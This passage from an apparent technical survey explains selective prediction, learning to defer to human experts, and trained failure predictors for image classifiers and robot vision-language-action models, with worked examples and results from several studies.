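The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and reported an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

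The confidence scores gave a good ranking but were poor probabilities. Confidence averaged 80% for wrong answers on CIFAR-10 and 91% when the digit classifier was given random noise. An agent that used these values in Chow's rule would answer far too often, so engineers have to set the threshold from labelled data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to detect unfamiliar inputs. For a program that labels words with their part of speech, the score was much better at detecting errors than unfamiliar inputs. They trained the program on the *Wall Street Journal* and got an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting its errors on that newspaper, but only 0.61 for telling newspaper text from blogs, which were unusually similar to the training text.

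Liang and colleagues found that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged but can change how the inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has the logits 3, 2 and −5, and another has 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so the first looks safer. Doubling the logits changes these values to 0.88 and 0.91, so the second looks safer. There is no natural scale for the logits, so a developer can make the same classifier look better or worse at selective prediction by rescaling them. Liang and colleagues propose measuring confidence by the margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. The margins here are 1 and 1.5, and doubling the logits preserves their order.

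### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gave 1% errors on one sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with m labelled examples held out from training. The user chooses a target risk r* and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and starts with a threshold near the middle. If n examples pass and k of those are wrong, it solves for b in

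Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the chance of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b, so b is a cautious upper limit on the error rate. If b is below r*, the algorithm lowers the threshold to answer more inputs, and otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats the step ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, and dividing δ by that number allows for the repeated looks at the same data.

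Because the bound is conservative, a strict target requires many examples. With 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.001, the right side is 0.0001. If 500 examples pass without an error, then (1 − b)^500 = 0.0001, which gives b of about 1.8%. Guaranteeing 1% would take about 920 passes without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 held-out images to decide when a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy should abstain. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 79% of a separate test set and was wrong on 0.92% of those answers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, one network had to abstain on about half the images to meet a 5% target and about three quarters to meet a 2% target.

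The guarantee assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, and it covers only the average error rate over answered inputs. Suppose 95% of the answered inputs are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are hard, with an error rate of 10.5%. The selective risk is then 1%. If hard inputs become half of what the agent answers, the risk rises to 5.5%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of input are unchanged.

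### The best possible selector

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a bad score forces the agent to abstain more. Heng and Soh derive what the ideal score would be. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of x among inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

or any increasing function of it, such as its logarithm, because a threshold depends only on the order of the scores.

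This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose a selector accepts some inputs with a low ratio and rejects others with a higher one. If two such groups contain the same number of correct answers, swapping them gives the agent as many correct answers as before but fewer wrong ones, so the original selector was not the best. No such swap is possible only when the selector accepts every input above some ratio and rejects every input below it.

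The ratio also has a direct link to competence. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is right about x:

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = a / (1 − a) × p_c(x) / p_w(x)

For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the first factor is 9, so an input with a ratio of 1/3 has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of a correct answer. Because the first factor is the same for every input, ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by competence. Maximum softmax probability is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being right. The margin is also optimal if that condition holds and nearly all the probability is on the top two labels.

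A novelty detector estimates a different ratio, p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar), or only its numerator. A hypothetical set of 1,000 inputs illustrates the effect of this difference.

| Kind of input | Number | Errors | Correct-to-wrong ratio | Familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 700 | 7 | 17.5 | yes |
| Brightened photographs | 100 | 3 | 5.7 | no |
| Blurred photographs of known classes | 100 | 40 | 0.26 | yes |
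| Photographs of a new class | 100 | 100 | 0 | no |

In this example, blurred photographs are common in the training data and brightened ones are absent. The agent can defer 200 inputs. If it uses the correct-to-wrong ratio, it defers the blurred photographs and the new class, which leaves 10 errors among 800 answers, a selective risk of 1.25%. With a perfect novelty detector, it defers the brightened photographs and the new class, which leaves 47 errors, or 5.9%. Coverage is the same in both cases.

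Heng and Soh examined this contrast experimentally by modifying the Mahalanobis distance. Their version fits one set of class averages to training images that the classifier labelled correctly and another to those it labelled wrongly, then compares a new image's distances to the two sets. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, using ImageNet photographs and shifted versions such as sketches and corrupted images. The modification reduced the average normalised area from 0.569 to 0.276. The same change to a nearest-neighbour detector reduced it from 0.474 to 0.225.

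The margin did slightly better than either, at 0.200, and it needs no record of errors. On product reviews from new users, the modified Mahalanobis score was far better than the original (0.422 against 0.750) but no better than maximum softmax probability (0.401). Most of the gain came from replacing the familiar-to-unfamiliar comparison with the right one, and the classifier's outputs already contained much of the same information.

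The scores also fall short of the theory's guarantee. In the theorem, p_c and p_w cover all inputs in deployment, including shifted ones. The modified distances estimate them from training images, so they are optimal only if errors in deployment fall in the same regions of feature space as errors in training. A classifier that gets almost all of its training images right also provides few errors to learn from.

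### Selective prediction under distribution shift

A distribution shift can raise the error rate at every coverage. It can also disrupt the confidence ranking, so that the most confident answers are no longer the most likely to be correct. Liang and colleagues tested for both effects with EVA, an ImageNet classifier with almost 89% accuracy. They measured its average selective risk at coverages up to 10%, where it gives only its most confident answers.

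| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 0.16% |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.5% | 0.24% |
| Ordinary and new-class | 13.1% | 1.04% |

Corruption, a covariate shift, made selective prediction moderately worse. New classes made it much worse, because the classifier sometimes gave them wrong labels with very high confidence. For most scores, including maximum softmax probability, selective risk rose steeply as coverage approached zero, almost to its level at full coverage. With these scores, a developer who raised the confidence threshold in response to the shift would have made the remaining answers less accurate, but the margin score avoided this problem.

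The margin's advantage did not carry over to pictures from wildlife cameras, where maximum softmax probability was slightly better at low coverage. Adding pictures from new locations, which were out-of-distribution by construction, hardly changed how well either score worked. The whole area for maximum softmax probability went from 0.100 to 0.101.

These results concern only the ranking of inputs, and Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work. Even with a good ranking, an agent whose threshold was set on unshifted data may make several times as many errors as its guarantee allowed when the data shift.

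### Comparing the agent with the human

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention. When a human takes over, the price depends on the input, because people find some inputs harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the agent on the loss of the whole system, an approach they named learning to defer. If s is 1 when the agent defers and 0 when it acts, the loss on one input is

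(1 − s) × (agent's loss) + s × (human's loss + γ)

where γ is a charge for asking. If the human's loss is a constant α, deferring always costs α + γ, and the problem reduces to Chow's with ε = α + γ. Abstaining at a fixed price is thus the special case in which the human is equally good at everything.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a skin cancer that lacks the usual dark pigment. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of classifying one such lesion correctly and the doctor has a 50% chance. An error has a loss of 100, and asking the doctor adds a loss of 5. The expected loss is 40 if the program answers and 5 + 50 = 55 if it defers. The program should therefore answer, even though it is weak on this lesion. Deferring would be better only if the doctor had more than a 65% chance of being right. Chow's rule with ε = 0.07 would defer, because the program's 40% chance of error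 is above 7%. That threshold is correct only if deferring has an expected loss of 7, and here the expected loss is 55.

To apply the comparison, the agent needs to estimate the human's accuracy on each input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one extra output to the classifier, which stands for deferral. For an input with correct label y, the training loss is

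−log p_y − [human correct] × log p_defer

where the bracket is 1 if the human labelled that example correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards the classifier for the right label, and the second rewards deferral only where the human was right. They prove that the ideal solution makes p_k equal to P(label k | x) / (1 + h) and p_defer equal to h / (1 + h), where h is the human's chance of being right about x. If the best label has a probability of 0.7 and the human is right with a probability of 0.8, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.44, and the agent defers. The denominators match, so picking the largest output amounts to picking whoever is more likely to be right.

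Training both parts together also lets a model that is too simple to learn everything concentrate on inputs that the human handles badly and leave the rest to the human. One set of simulations used linear models and two groups of inputs, one of which the human handled as well as possible. Joint training did 6.4 percentage points better on average than a system that estimated the two accuracies separately.

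The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 images with labels sampled from real annotators, who were right about 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for separate estimates, but it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. Per hundred images, that is about 28 more questions for 1.2 fewer errors. If each question carries a penalty of 5 and each error a penalty of 100, the extra questions add 140 and the avoided errors remove 120, so the more accurate system has the higher total penalty. The training loss included no penalty for asking, but one is easy to add. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as the human's error multiplied by a weight, plus a constant.

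Better average accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as hateful or offensive when they were in African American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated human with the same accuracy on both groups. When the more confident of the two decided each case, the gap was 0.449, roughly double the classifier's.

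### A clinical comparison

A trained deferral output is more complicated than a confidence threshold, and its extra parts can fail. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two for glaucoma screening. Glaucoma is an eye disease that can cause blindness, and it appeared in about 3% of the 101,442 retinal photographs they used. A program that labeled every eye healthy would be about 97% accurate, so they averaged the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on diseased eyes. Before any deferral, the seven systems tested scored between 0.67 and 0.77, and several missed about half of the glaucoma cases.

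Good deferral should raise accuracy on the photographs that the program keeps. The two systems with a trained deferral output deferred the right photographs at first, but their performance declined once one was deferring around 15% of photographs and the other around 40%. One had learned to defer mostly glaucoma photographs, whether or not it was likely to misclassify them. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also produced large jumps in how often the systems deferred.

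Accuracy rose with deferral, as intended, for three of the five uncertainty thresholds. One of these was a simple threshold on the softmax output. The most promising, SWAG, samples ten slightly different versions of the network and measures how much their answers vary. It kept working when the researchers blurred the photographs or added noise, whereas the trained outputs became less reliable. But no system classified photographs from a camera absent from the training data well enough to test deferral meaningfully.

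The study is evidence against training a deferral output on one dataset and trusting it on others. It is weaker evidence about comparing the agent with the human, because both trained systems used a constant penalty for deferral and learned nothing about any doctor's errors. Madras and colleagues call this learning to reject. No doctor took part, and the results do not show how many of the deferred patients would have received a correct diagnosis.

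### How people perform after a deferral

Most methods for learning to defer treat the human's accuracy on a given input as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If only accuracy matters, a program with a 78% chance of correctly clearing a particular healthy scan should defer that scan early in the morning and keep it late in the morning.

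Mou and colleagues make the deferral output depend on whether the human was right on recent cases. In simulations with image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech, this improved accuracy over systems that ignored time. In use, however, the system gets the human's results only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it also stops collecting the results that would show when the radiologist has recovered.

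How the system hands over a case also affects the human's accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a program that checks whether pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. It deferred about 1% of the pictures. It was 97.8% accurate on the pictures it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred, so it had deferred the harder ones.

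The researchers then showed 80 deferred pictures to each of 198 people recruited online, choosing the pictures so that the program was right on half. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a message that the program had deferred, 20 with the program's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants' accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral message alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they did not record response times, which might have tested this.

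Showing the prediction reduced average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction without the deferral note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the program was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the program was wrong, to 41.9%, which is below chance. People tended to struggle with the same pictures as the program. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong, so they were easiest to sway when its prediction was wrong.

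These figures matter because the deferral rule needs the human's error rate on deferred inputs. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of a broader set of these pictures correctly. A developer who used that figure would assume a human error rate of 4%, but the people in the experiment were wrong on about 40% of the deferred pictures. If each error costs 100, the 3.5 percentage points gained from the deferral note also save 3.5 per question, which is most of the 5 it costs to ask the human.

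Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same message to work best everywhere. Two conservation experts who took the test also did better when told of the deferral, but adding a prediction to that message affected them somewhat differently. Developers would have to repeat the measurement for their own task, with the people who will receive the deferrals and the message they will see.

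## Models trained to predict failure

The confidence scores in selective prediction usually come from the agent's own outputs. A failure predictor is a second model, trained on a record of the agent's successes and failures to estimate the chance that the agent will fail. Engineers build one in five steps:

1. Run the agent many times on tasks like those it will face, and save its inputs and internal activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an output).
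2. Label each run a success or a failure.
3. Train a second model to predict the label from the inputs, the activations or both.
4. Choose a threshold using labelled runs that were not part of the second model's training.
5. In deployment, compute the score as the agent works, and raise an alarm when the score passes the threshold.

A second model, trained to predict when the agent will fail, can raise an alarm that stops the agent or hands the task to a human. This model doesn't have to solve the task, so it can be much smaller than the agent. Researchers also use this method to predict whether a language model's answer will be right.

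### ConfidNet and DEUP

ConfidNet is an early example for image classifiers. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) notes that the maximum softmax probability tends to be high even when the classifier is wrong. It proposes using the true class probability instead, which is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "truck" 0.1, the maximum is 0.6 whatever the picture contains, but the true class probability is 0.6 if the picture shows a cat and 0.3 if it shows a dog.

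If the true class probability is above 1/2, the answer must be right, because no other label can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, the answer must be wrong, because some label always has at least 1/K. Between those values the answer could be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that in practice the probabilities for right and wrong answers overlap very little.

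In deployment nobody knows the correct label, so a second network, ConfidNet, is trained to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The classifier is trained first and then frozen. ConfidNet passes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer through five layers of its own, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true class probability. Finally, a separate copy of the feature layers is fine-tuned for ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. ConfidNet identified errors better than maximum softmax probability on every dataset tested, with the largest gains on small models and simple images. A later paper on the method, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), turns the estimate into a trigger by applying a threshold, as in selective prediction.

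Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, or DEUP, trains its second model on the agent's errors on new examples. *DEUP* (2021) then subtracts an estimate of the error that nobody could avoid given the same input:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Here e(x) is the predicted error, a(x) is the unavoidable part (aleatoric uncertainty), and u(x) is the part that more data or a better model could remove (epistemic uncertainty). The error predictor can take a density score as an input, and training on recorded errors then determines how much weight novelty gets.

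Whether a deferral trigger should use e(x) or u(x) depends on the human. The deferral rule is equivalent to deferring when p_A − p_H > c / L. If the human does as well as anyone could with the same input, then p_H equals a(x), and the left side is u(x). Suppose the agent fails on 30% of some blurred photographs and the best possible observer would fail on 27%. Asking a human then avoids at most 3 failures in 100. If a failure costs 100 and a question costs 5, each question saves at most 3 on average, so asking is not worthwhile. But a doctor who also knows the patient's history may have a failure rate well below a(x), so the trigger would need e(x) and a separate estimate of the doctor's error.

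### When a second model can know more than the first

A classifier's predicted probabilities already provide an estimate of its own error. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model can estimate this error more accurately.

The main setting has two labels, 0 and 1. The classifier gives label 1 the probability p(x), and one possible loss is (y − p(x))², where y is the correct label. The classifier's implied self-estimate is p(x) × (1 − p(x)), which would be the expected loss if p(x) were the true probability. A second model also predicts the loss, and its advantage is the self-estimate's mean squared error minus its own.

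The answer depends on a property called multicalibration. A classifier is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes both overall and within many subgroups, which may overlap. Suppose a program screens 1,000 X-rays, gives every patient a 6% chance of disease and reports them all as healthy. If 60 patients have the disease, the program is calibrated overall. But if 500 of the X-rays come from hospital A, where 10 patients are ill, and 500 from hospital B, where 50 are, the true rates are 2% and 10%, so the program is not multicalibrated with respect to hospitals.

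The size of the violation is

multicalibration error = max over c in C of | E[(y − p(x)) × c(x)] |

where C is a set of weighting functions with values between −1 and 1. The function that is 1 for hospital B and 0 for hospital A gives 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.02.

At the 7% threshold from the first section, the program never defers if it uses its own error estimate of 6%. A second model, given the hospital as an input, predicts a 2% chance of error in hospital A and 10% in hospital B, so a program that uses these predictions defers every patient in B.

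The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues makes the connection general. For a class F of second models,

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

F′ consists of F and some additional models that adjust the self-estimate towards or away from a member of F. Each weighting function in C is the difference between a second model's estimate and the self-estimate, multiplied by the change in loss when the label goes from 0 to 1. For squared loss, this change is 1 − 2p(x). In the X-ray example, the best advantage and the multicalibration error are both about 0.0012, between the bounds of 0.0006 and 0.035.

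The first inequality holds because a second model can beat the self-estimate only if its corrections correlate with the self-estimate's errors. Those errors equal (y − p(x)) × (1 − 2p(x)), so the corrections also identify inputs on which p(x) is wrong. The developer of the X-ray program could therefore use the second model to replace 6% with 2% and 10%. The program's self-estimate would then be as good as the second model's estimate.

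A second model that uses the same information as the first is useful only if the first has correctable errors. Experiments on credit default and bank marketing records support this. Second models added almost nothing to logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated within subgroups, but helped more with methods that were not. ConfidNet used only its classifiers' own features and images, so its gains probably mean that the classifiers' probabilities could have been improved.

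But a simple second model that has extra information can predict errors in even a perfectly multicalibrated model. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has its doctors' observations and the patients' histories.

When p(x) = 1/2, squared loss is 1/4 whichever label is correct, so the loss is already known even if the true probability is far from 1/2. Deferral triggers usually depend on whether an answer is right or wrong, which is measured by 0-1 loss. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the result to 0-1 loss and connects how well a classifier can predict its own mistakes with how close its ranking of inputs is to the ideal ranking.

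### Reading a robot's hidden states

A robot's control program typically outputs movements but no probability of success, so a second model that predicts failure has more to add. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in *SAFE* that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% at new ones.

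Their method, SAFE, reads the model's hidden state, a vector e_t that the last layer computes at step t before the model turns it into an action. A small network g converts each vector into a number, a function σ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training pushes s_t towards its maximum, t, at every step of a failed run and towards 0 at every step of a successful one. This requires only one label per run. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

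The sum can only grow, so a fixed threshold would eventually flag long runs that were going well. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful calibration runs at step t, and h_t is a margin. Functional conformal prediction, an extension of the conformal method to whole curves, sets the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − α. If α is 0.1, at most 10% of successful runs should raise a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, the false alarm rate exceeded α in three of five settings.

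One of the simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector could identify them perfectly by counting steps. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. SAFE's average AUROC on unseen simulated tasks was then 0.78, while scores based on the probabilities of the robot's action tokens reached only 0.54 to 0.62. On a physical robot arm, no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks, perhaps because the failures were too varied to share a pattern.

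### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how well novelty predicts failure. They ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, 1,400 times on ten simulated tasks while changing the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, layout or the robot's starting position. A trained novelty detector distinguished changed scenes from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Yet the robot succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 changed runs, or 54%. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for changed cameras, and a predictor that used only the type of change predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.674.

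Their failure predictor combines the type of change with statistics of the robot's movements and an average of its hidden states. In runs of up to 220 actions, its AUROC rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. SAFE, retrained on the same data, reached 0.806 after 60 actions.

At that point the predictor's current score flagged 70.7% of the runs that would fail and 12.5% of those that would succeed. But many scores had crossed the threshold earlier and then fallen back. With those earlier alarms included, the predictor had flagged 83.5% of the runs that would fail and 50.7% of those that would succeed. A trigger that hands over control at the first alarm would therefore have interrupted about half of the successful runs.

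In the full system, the failure predictor scores only the runs that the novelty detector flags. The detector classified 216 of the changed runs as ordinary, so they received no risk score, and 45 of them failed. Runs in ordinary scenes aren't scored either, so this design cannot catch failures like the school-bus case.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more robust to such changes. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, and ran the robot again, then used the new runs both to train the predictor and to set its threshold. They compared the result with SAFE but not with a novelty detector. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over nine values of α.

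| Robot model and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but for π0 on the physical arm both had a lower F1 score than raising an alarm on every run. Indiscriminate alarms get a high F1 when most runs fail, so this result doesn't make the constant alarm a good trigger, but it does show that SAFECAST missed a large share of the failures there. The paper also reports gains in area under the ROC curve, but it computes the area only over the thresholds it tested, so an area of 0.5 does not correspond to guessing.

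### How early the alarm comes

A robot asked to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and drop it only at the end. SAFE's training treats every step of that run as part of a failure, including the good grasp. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find the bad steps without anyone labelling them. Their method compares a failed run with a successful one and penalises the predictor by

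max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

The penalty is zero once the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by a margin m. A second penalty treats the step with the sharpest rise in score as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it.

Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Guessing would score 0.5. Replacing uniform labels with their method raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0. Alarms came close to the moment that a language model had marked on the videos as the start of the failure. That may be soon enough to stop the robot from making things worse, but the robot may already have dropped an object by the time a human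 takes over.

A monitor can warn earlier by evaluating an action before the robot carries it out. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate risk from the current camera images and another to predict how the representation of the scene will change after the proposed actions. The first network also scores the predicted scene, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

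With OpenVLA, the first alarm in a failed run came on average 33% of the way through, compared with 64% for the better version of SAFE. These averages count a missed failure as 100%. With π0, however, the same version of SAFE was slightly earlier (38% against 40%). Giving the second network actions from a different run lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665, so its warnings depended on the proposed action.

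A method can raise alarms early and still predict failure poorly. Another method in the π0 comparison raised its first alarm after 16% of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531, barely better than guessing.

### Comparisons with novelty detectors

Three of these studies compared failure predictors with methods from OOD detection. The table gives the best of those methods in each test, excluding hybrids that add other signals.

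| Study | Test | Measure | Failure predictor | Best OOD baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Simulated, unseen tasks | AUROC | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| Gu and colleagues | Physical arm, unseen tasks | AUROC | at most 0.64 | 0.603 |
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, unseen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.834 | 0.639 |
| Park and colleagues | π0, unseen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.892 | 0.681 |
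| Park and colleagues | π0.5, unseen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.713 | 0.704 |
| Park and colleagues | Physical arm, unseen cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.914 | 0.681 |
| Park and colleagues | Physical arm, unseen kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.972 | 0.837 |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy | 0.770 | 0.715 |
| Liu and colleagues | π0 | Balanced accuracy | 0.865 | 0.874 |
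| Liu and colleagues | π0.5 | Balanced accuracy | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fast-WAM | Balanced accuracy | 0.779 | 0.585 |

The failure predictors did better in every row but one. However, Gu et al. and Park et al. also gave their baselines failure data. For example, the distance-based scores in SAFE's experiments subtract the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones, much like Heng and Soh's modified Mahalanobis distance. The rows from these two papers therefore compare two ways of using failure data, and probably understate the gap between a failure predictor and a pure novelty detector.

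The baselines used by Liu and colleagues look for deviations from successful runs, which is closer to pure novelty detection. The results are less one-sided, as ReAP's lead was large only for Fast-WAM, and the best novelty detector beat both versions of SAFE on the other three robot models. FIPER, which needs no failure data and combines novelty with uncertainty about actions, had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP for OpenVLA (0.808 against 0.770), but on average its first alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run. On three physical tasks, ReAP had a higher balanced accuracy than the best novelty detector: 0.713 against 0.664 for folding cloth, 0.900 against 0.893 for stacking plates, and 0.800 against 0.695 for picking up cubes.

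A record of failures helped in most tests, but the benefit varied greatly with the robot model and the method. A developer can't assume that a trained predictor will beat a novelty detector without testing both on their robot.

### Scarce failures

Failures take a lot of work to collect. For the physical arm, Gu and colleagues gathered 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 labelled runs. A better agent fails less often, so collecting each failure takes more runs. In the original scenes that Rajaprakash and colleagues used for training, π0 failed in only 16 of 452 simulated runs.

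One way to train with few errors is to extract more information from each example. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet to predict the true class probability, which, unlike a right-or-wrong label, distinguishes a narrow success from a comfortable one. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that this finer information improves failure detection when there are very few errors.

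Another way to get failure data is to provoke failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues changed the scene or instruction in simulated π0 runs. Of the 87 runs they kept for training, 15 were failures, though their filter for near-duplicates may have affected that proportion. They also trained a predictor entirely in simulation and used physical runs only to set the threshold. Its F1 on the physical arm was 0.523, against 0.478 for a predictor trained and calibrated on the smaller set of physical runs. Simulation can also supply failures that would be dangerous to collect on a real robot, if the simulator can reproduce them. Methods such as FIPER and VLA-FAIL need no failure data.

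### Retrained agents

A failure predictor models the agent that produced its training runs. Retraining that agent changes its scope, as the software releases did in the school-bus case, so some of the old labels become wrong. If the predictor reads the agent's hidden states, retraining can also change what those states represent. Gu and colleagues had to train separate predictors for two versions of the same robot model because the versions had different internal features.

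Refitting the predictor is quick, since SAFE usually trains in under a minute on one graphics processor. Collecting the new runs takes most of the effort. ReAP's first network avoids part of the problem because it reads camera images, whose meaning doesn't change when the robot's model does. But it still learned which scenes led to failure for the old model. Engineers can also recompute a density score like the one in DEUP when the training set grows. The new score reflects which inputs have become familiar, but not whether the retrained agent handles them.

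### Unfamiliar inputs

The predictor is also a trained model, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training data, which is when a warning may matter most. In Park and colleagues' cube tasks, SAFE's balanced accuracy was 0.992 on tasks from its training set and 0.797 on new ones.

SAFECAST's remedy is to include changed scenes and instructions in the predictor's training data. This works best when engineers can anticipate the changes, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still do worse under changes they did not include. Adding more kinds of change does not reliably help. When they pooled all their variations, including new lighting and table textures, the predictor generally did worse than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

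Novelty detectors are also unreliable on new tasks, because a new task makes every run look unfamiliar, including the successful ones. In Park and colleagues' OpenVLA tests, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.670 on familiar tasks to 0.513 on new ones, even with failure data.

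## Competence models that a robot can plan with

Most of the failure predictors described so far raise an alarm after the robot has begun to act, when it can do little except stop or hand over control. A robot that estimates its chance of failure earlier can also change its plan, for example by taking a longer corridor that it is likely to get through or by arranging for a human to supervise the difficult part.

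### Learning where a vision system errs

Introspective perception means predicting when a robot's vision system will fail. A second model estimates from the raw camera image how wrong the vision system will be. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes such a model, built for a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera.

The training labels required no human annotation. During data-collection flights, one program estimated distances from the single camera while another used a pair of stereo cameras, which measure depth more reliably. Each program sorted a set of possible flight paths into safe ones and likely collisions. The stereo results served as the reference, so the label for an image was the share of paths that the single-camera program sorted the same way. If the two programs agreed on 60 of 78 paths, the label would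 be 77%.

When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.5, the drone made an emergency manoeuvre, moving without rotating until its images improved. It flew over 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene, much further than without the predictor. But Daftry and colleagues had designed the short list of manoeuvres by hand, so the prediction did not yet influence the route.

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) used a similar check to find which part of an image causes an error. Its wheeled robot detected obstacles with stereo cameras and carried a depth sensor for reference. Both systems checked whether the area was clear at each point on a grid on the floor ahead. If only the cameras detected an obstacle, the label was a false positive, and if only the depth sensor did, it was a false negative. The program stored each label with the matching patch of the camera image, and 1.4 km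 of driving produced about 6 million patches.

A network trained on these patches predicts both the location and the type of an error. The type matters for planning because a phantom obstacle only delays the robot, while a missed one can cause a collision. The network's accuracy was over 96% on the 70% of patches where it was least uncertain, about 6 percentage points higher than on all patches.

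Only a few robots in a fleet need the reference sensor, because the others can use the trained network. But the quality of the labels depends on how well the reference sensor works. Sunlight interfered with the depth sensor, which limited outdoor training. An obstacle that both systems miss is labeled "correctly clear".

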